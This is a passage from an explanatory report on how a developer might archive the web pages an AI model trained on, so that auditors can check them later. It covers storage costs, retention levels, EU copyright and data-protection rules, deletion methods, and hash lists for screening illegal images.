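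When a learner returns to an unchanged page, a revisit record can replace a second copy. Common Crawl (2026) uses such records, but there seems to be no published figure for how much space they save. In the August crawl, about 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages had addresses new to Common Crawl, so revisit records could have replaced at most the other two thirds. The real share is probably much lower, since even a new date or advertisement in the HTML changes the hash. As a rough comparison, 38% of the Conceptual Captions images still online after five years had their original bytes.

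Revisit records also complicate a time limit on storage. Suppose a learner reads the embassy's page every day and the page stays the same all year. The archive then holds one full copy and 364 short revisit records. If the developer deletes the first copy under a 12-month limit, the remaining records still show that the page had not changed, but nobody can read the page. The software should therefore move the full copy to the oldest record still within the limit.

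For pages that change slightly, the developer could store one full copy and then only the changes. In an invented example, if a 43.6-kilobyte page changed every day, a year of full copies would take up 15.9 megabytes. If each change took 1 kilobyte, the first copy and 364 changes would take up 0.41 megabytes, or 97% less. The saving would be much smaller for pages that a site largely rewrites each day.

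To see the last version, however, the auditor would have to apply all 364 changes in order, and one damaged change would corrupt every later version. If the developer also kept a full copy every 30 days, the year's versions would take up about 0.92 megabytes, and damage could affect at most a month of them. The hash should cover the rebuilt page, so the auditor can confirm that the software rebuilt it correctly. WARC has no record type for differences, so the developer would also have to preserve the software that rebuilds the pages.

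Moving files to cold storage keeps all the bytes and reduces the price by 94% in Google's case, but retrieval fees discourage routine checks. Recomputing the hashes of the first year's pages would cost $740 in retrieval fees alone each time. A developer could keep the extracted text and the index in ordinary storage, which has no retrieval fees, and the full WARC files in the archive class. An auditor would then search the text first and retrieve only the suspect pages.

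### Four levels of retention

A developer who doesn't want to keep everything can choose how much to record for each page. In the table below, each level includes everything in the levels above it.

| What the developer keeps | Can an investigator detect a change? | Can they see the content? | Can they find other affected training data? | Can the developer retrain from the same input? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
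| URL and time | No, only that a page has disappeared | No | Only pages from the same site or period | No |
| Plus hash | Yes, but not what changed | No, unless someone else has a matching copy | Exact copies at other addresses too | No |
| Plus extracted text | Yes, including new wording | The text, but not the layout, code or images | Also pages with the same phrase or similar text | Yes, if this is the text the model received |
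| Plus full WARC | Yes, including changes in code and headers | Everything the crawler stored | Also pages with the same hidden code or server address | Yes, and with a different extractor |

Common Crawl's URL index takes up about 103 bytes per page, although it has more fields than the first level needs. A SHA-256 hash adds 32 bytes, the compressed text about 3,000, and the WARC record about 43,600. At a million pages a day, five years of ordinary storage would cost about $110 for the first level, $140 with hashes added, $3,250 with text as well, and $48,400 with WARC records too.

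In the visa fee example, the URL and date alone weren't enough to find the cause of the error, but a hash might help. If the Wayback Machine has a copy from that week with a fee of 60 euros, and the copy's original bytes match the hash, the learner received the correct fee and the mistake happened later. If no copy matches, the auditor still doesn't know what the page contained.

With the extracted text, the auditor can read "A visa costs 40 euros" and search the rest of the learner's reading for the same sentence. The full WARC record might show that the sentence was hidden from visitors, which would suggest an attack rather than an outdated fee. The auditor could then look for the same hidden code on other sites, including pages where the attacker used different words.

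The third level is the best value for the developer because it allows both text searches and retraining for about 7% of the full archive's five-year price. For retraining, the developer also has to separately log the order of the texts, the training settings and the starting weights. Even then, the new model may not match the old one exactly, because parallel computation can introduce small numerical differences.

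The extracted text alone can't show a fault in the extractor, because it would contain the same mistake. A developer could keep the full WARC files for one year after each visit and the text for five, at a cost of about $19,400 in ordinary storage.

### What copyright law allows

Most web pages are under copyright, and storing one makes a copy. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies, with suitable security, for research purposes that include verifying results.

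Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies, but it lets them keep copies only for as long as text and data mining requires, and it doesn't mention verification. A company could argue that checking what its model learned is part of the mining. A publisher could reply that the mining ended when the training did, and that the difference in wording between the two articles was deliberate. The directive's text doesn't settle this, so a company that plans to keep full pages for ten years can't assume that Article 4 covers them.

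Article 4 also doesn't apply if the rights owner has expressly reserved those rights, for example in a machine-readable notice. The notice may change later, so a developer needs evidence of its wording at the time of the visit. Saving each site's robots.txt file would provide some of that evidence. Common Crawl's robots.txt files for August take up 0.14 tebibytes, less than 0.2% of the size of its pages. Owners may also reserve their rights elsewhere, such as in a site's terms, and the snapshots should include those notices if the learner's software relied on them.

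Publishers sometimes ask an archive to remove pages it already holds. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, which shows who asked but doesn't prove that the pages are gone. When Common Crawl was accused of misleading publishers, its director publicly called the accusations "untrue", according to PPC Land. A developer could avoid some of this uncertainty by letting outsiders inspect a dated log of every deletion.

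### Personal data and illegal material

Web pages often contain people's names, comments and photographs. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest and for scientific research, with safeguards, but a company's internal audit archive doesn't automatically qualify as either. Possible future use is a weak purpose, so the developer should set a retention period for each kind of record and be able to justify it.

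Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to hold it. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims and for research that erasure would seriously impair. The developer has to consider each request and can't refuse them all to keep the archive complete.

Keeping less of a page can make deletion requests harder to handle. If a woman asks a developer to delete everything about her, the developer can search the extracted text for her name. With only URLs and hashes, it couldn't find most of the pages that mention her, even though a model might have learned from them. Deleting the snapshots doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer has to deal with the model separately.

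Some material is illegal to hold. Directive 2011/93 requires EU member states to punish intentional possession of child sexual abuse material without a legal right to hold it. A crawler can download such an image accidentally, but a developer who knowingly kept it for an audit could be committing a crime. Reporting duties and exceptions differ between countries, so the developer needs a procedure for handling these files before the crawl begins. Staff should not have to decide by themselves whether to copy a file somewhere safe.

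### Deleting the page and keeping a note

When a developer has to delete a snapshot, it can leave a short note in its place. The note might give the fetch's sequence number and date, the snapshot's hash, the deletion date and the general reason, such as "erasure request". An auditor can then tell a documented deletion from a missing record. The hash tree stays valid because its proofs need only the hash of the deleted snapshot. If somebody else lawfully holds a copy of the page, the auditor can use the hash to check whether it matches what the learner received.

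Deleting a page takes some work because it shares a WARC file with about 21,000 others. The developer has to write a new version of the file without the page, check the other records, update the index, and delete every copy of the old version, including backups. Google's archive class has a minimum storage period of 365 days, and rewriting a file sooner incurs an early deletion charge. This charge and the retrieval fee together come to less than 6 cents for a typical file. Ten thousand deletion requests, each involving a different file, would cost up to about $560, not counting staff time.

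Another way to make pages deletable is for the recorder to encrypt each one with its own secret key and store the keys separately. The keys for a million pages would take up about 32 megabytes. To delete a page, the developer destroys its key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key. The developer should also encrypt the page's extracted text with the same key.

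The hash may still identify the content, which is a serious objection to keeping it. As in the visa fee example, somebody can hash likely versions of a short text until one matches. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can compute that many hashes in seconds. A long page is much harder to guess, but someone who already has a copy can hash it once to confirm that the learner read it. Even that could reveal something if the page is about a person's illness or debts. The URL in the note may also contain a name, so the developer may have to delete it along with the page.

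The GDPR treats data as personal if someone could link it to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people. A hash of a page could therefore be personal data for a developer who also has the URL or a backup of the page, but not for an outsider who has only a list of hashes.

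Adding a long random number to the page before hashing it stops anyone from confirming a guess at the page's contents, as long as the number stays secret. If the developer destroys the number when it deletes the page, the hash reveals almost nothing, but the auditor can no longer use it to check another copy or find exact duplicates in the training data. An independent organisation could hold the random numbers and answer only specific questions, such as whether a given copy matches, but it would have to destroy a number whenever the law required full erasure.

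Child protection organisations maintain lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and a developer's crawler can compare each file with these lists before storing it. LAION used such lists to find the links it removed from its dataset. The hashes must be made without secret random numbers, since different organisations must get the same value for the same file. The lists often include perceptual hashes to match resized images, but they can't include an image that nobody has reported yet.
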